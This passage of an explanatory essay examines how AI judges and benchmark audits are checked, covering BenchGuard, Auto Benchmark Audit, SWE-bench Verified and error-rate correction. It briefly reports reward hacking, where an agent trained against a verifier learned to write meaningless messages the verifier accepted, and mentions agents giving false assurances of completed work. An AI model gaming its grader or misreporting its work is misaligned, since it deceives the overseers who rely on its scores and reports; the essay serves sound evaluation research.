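The labels record the verdict expected from the verifier, which doesn't always match whether the agent did what the user wanted. The verifier doesn't accept equivalent ways to carry out an action, so it rejects a message sent through a different app from the one in the reference solution. If the labellers followed the same rule, their labels could not reveal cases where the rule is too strict.

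A judge that does well on ordinary runs can also still fail when an agent is trained against it. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier to reward an agent during training, the agent learned to write meaningless messages that the verifier's language model accepted. Adding a check on the style of the messages stopped this. A judge used to train an agent therefore needs new tests on the trained agent's output.

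### Audits of whole benchmarks

A judge can work exactly as its programmers intended and still be wrong if the instructions, reference solution or tests behind it contain errors. Controls built from a faulty reference solution will not expose those errors. *BENCHGUARD* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to look for contradictions among all of a task's materials.

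BenchGuard checked 102 tasks from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark for scientific data analysis that nine subject experts had helped validate. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 of the defects BenchGuard found. One task named the wrong input file, and another asked for something impossible.

The authors' confirmation is good evidence that these 12 defects are real. But Tu and colleagues then use the same 12 to measure BenchGuard's recall, and report that five models together found all of them when the models could also see agents' programs. The selection is circular, because a defect could enter the list only if the audit had found it. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that other defects may remain.

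In a better second test, Tu and colleagues divided experts' revisions to 17 of 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench into 24 separate issues. The best single model identified 13 of the issues exactly, and 20 were identified by at least one of the five models. All five also detected that one reference program silently dropped two samples, an error the experts had not flagged.

This test also has weaknesses. Together, the models reported 383 findings on the 50 tasks, which gave them many chances to match an issue. A language model decided what counted as a match, with instructions to choose the closer category when in doubt. Tu and colleagues describe the expert review as independent, but three of BenchGuard's six authors work at Phylo, which published the revised tasks.

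*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) applied a similar method on a much larger scale. Its tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, gives an agent access to a benchmark's files and has it judge whether competent people who saw only the instructions could produce a solution that passes the tests. The audit examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major problem in 25.7% of them. The rate was highest, at 42.2%, for safety and alignment benchmarks, where the most common problems were in the evaluation itself, such as unreliable model judges.

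These percentages come from the auditor's own verdicts. Human reviewers examined 56 of its major findings and judged 73% to be correct (95% interval about 60% to 83%), or 91% including partly correct ones. The reviewed findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks, so the auditor's precision may differ on the safety benchmarks.

To find out what the audit missed, Wang and colleagues used corrections that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had made without seeing the audit's findings. They extracted 21 issues from these corrections, and the audit had found 14 of them. The maintainers' independence makes these issues a fairer test of recall than the 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench.

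A simpler comparison suggests that the audit can miss many flawed tasks. OpenAI's engineers found serious flaws in 82 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On what appears to be the same set of 500 tasks, Auto Benchmark Audit reported major problems in only 21 when it read the task files without any record of agents' runs. It therefore reported major problems in at most about a quarter of the 82 flawed tasks, although the two audits may have used different thresholds for what counts as serious.

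### Whether auditing by language models brings the circularity back

A language model that audits a benchmark may make some of the same mistakes as the models the benchmark tests. How much this matters depends on how the evaluator uses the audit's results.

When the audit reports a defect, someone else can check it. If the tests require a function name that the instruction never mentions, anyone can confirm this by reading both files, so it doesn't matter that a language model found the problem. The auditor is then doing the same job as a judge inside a search.

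When the audit reports nothing, there is no finding to check, so the evaluator has to rely on the auditor's recall. If that recall was measured on defects that language models discovered, shared blind spots will make it look too high. Wang and colleagues ran their tool with Claude Opus 4.6 and found 10 of the 12 defects that BenchGuard had found in ScienceAgentBench. But BenchGuard also used Claude Opus 4.6, so a defect that this model tends to overlook was less likely to be among the 12.

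Using an audit to correct scores is also risky because scores can rise even when the auditor is wrong. Wang and colleagues report that average performance on SWE-bench Verified rose by 9.9% after they removed the flagged tasks. The removed tasks could have been broken, or they could just have been hard. Suppose agents solve 60 of 100 sound tasks, and an auditor wrongly flags 20 of which they solve only four. Removing those 20 leaves 56 successes in 80 tasks, which raises the score from 60% to 70%. Wang and colleagues report a statistical test against the explanation that flagged tasks are just hard, for the extra problems their tool finds when it can see agents' runs. A human review of the removed tasks would be more direct evidence.

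They also exclude benchmarks of evaluation methods from their audit because auditing them would be "circular". This exclusion is broader than necessary. An auditor could still find a contradiction in such a benchmark, and a person could confirm it. The audit would be circular if the auditor's verdict were final.

A language model may agree closely with another judge on a test sample and still be wrong about many of the failures it reports when failures are rare. Chen used a simple rule to detect runs in which an agent had stalled, then had a model classify 106 of those runs and 106 others without seeing the rule's results. The model and the rule agreed on 98.1% of the 210 readable answers. But the rule classified only 2.5% of all 4,320 runs as stalled. If the rule was always right and the model's error rates stayed the same across all the runs, only about 56% of the runs the model labeled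 as stalled would have stalled.

### Where the regress can stop

Many checks on a judge don't require another judge that is just as complicated and fallible, so testing a judge need not lead to an endless regress. For example, if an agent says goodbye without changing anything and the harness records a completed booking change, anyone can show that something is wrong by repeating the run and looking at the reservation.

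Checking whether a transcript contains a false assurance is harder, because people have to interpret it and will sometimes be wrong. Their mistakes limit the accuracy of the result, but they don't make it worthless. Suppose a judge reports failure in 30% of runs, and human labels show that it has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. The evaluator can estimate the true failure rate as

(reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate) = (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 25%

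Now suppose that a random 2% of the human labels are wrong, regardless of the judge's verdict. The evaluator would measure slightly different error rates for the judge and estimate that the agent fails in 26% of runs. Another round of checking could correct the one-percentage-point error, but the agent would still fail in about a quarter of runs.

The result is much worse if the reviewers see the judge's verdicts and accept them without checking. The judge will then appear to have perfect recall and no false positives, and the estimate will stay at 30%. Adding reviewers who do the same will not improve the estimate.

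An evaluator can therefore stop checking when two conditions hold. The last check must rest on something people can inspect for themselves, such as the database, the agent's messages or a control that anyone can repeat. The remaining errors must also be too small to change the decision. An uncertainty of one percentage point doesn't matter if the question is whether an agent fails more than 10% of the time, but it does if the evaluator is choosing between two agents whose failure rates differ by one point.

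The stopping point applies only to the setup that the evaluator tested. The same reward function code from τ-bench worked correctly with τ-bench's own runner but failed with Chen's harness. An evaluator who moves a judge to a new harness should repeat the controls, which takes only a few runs per task.
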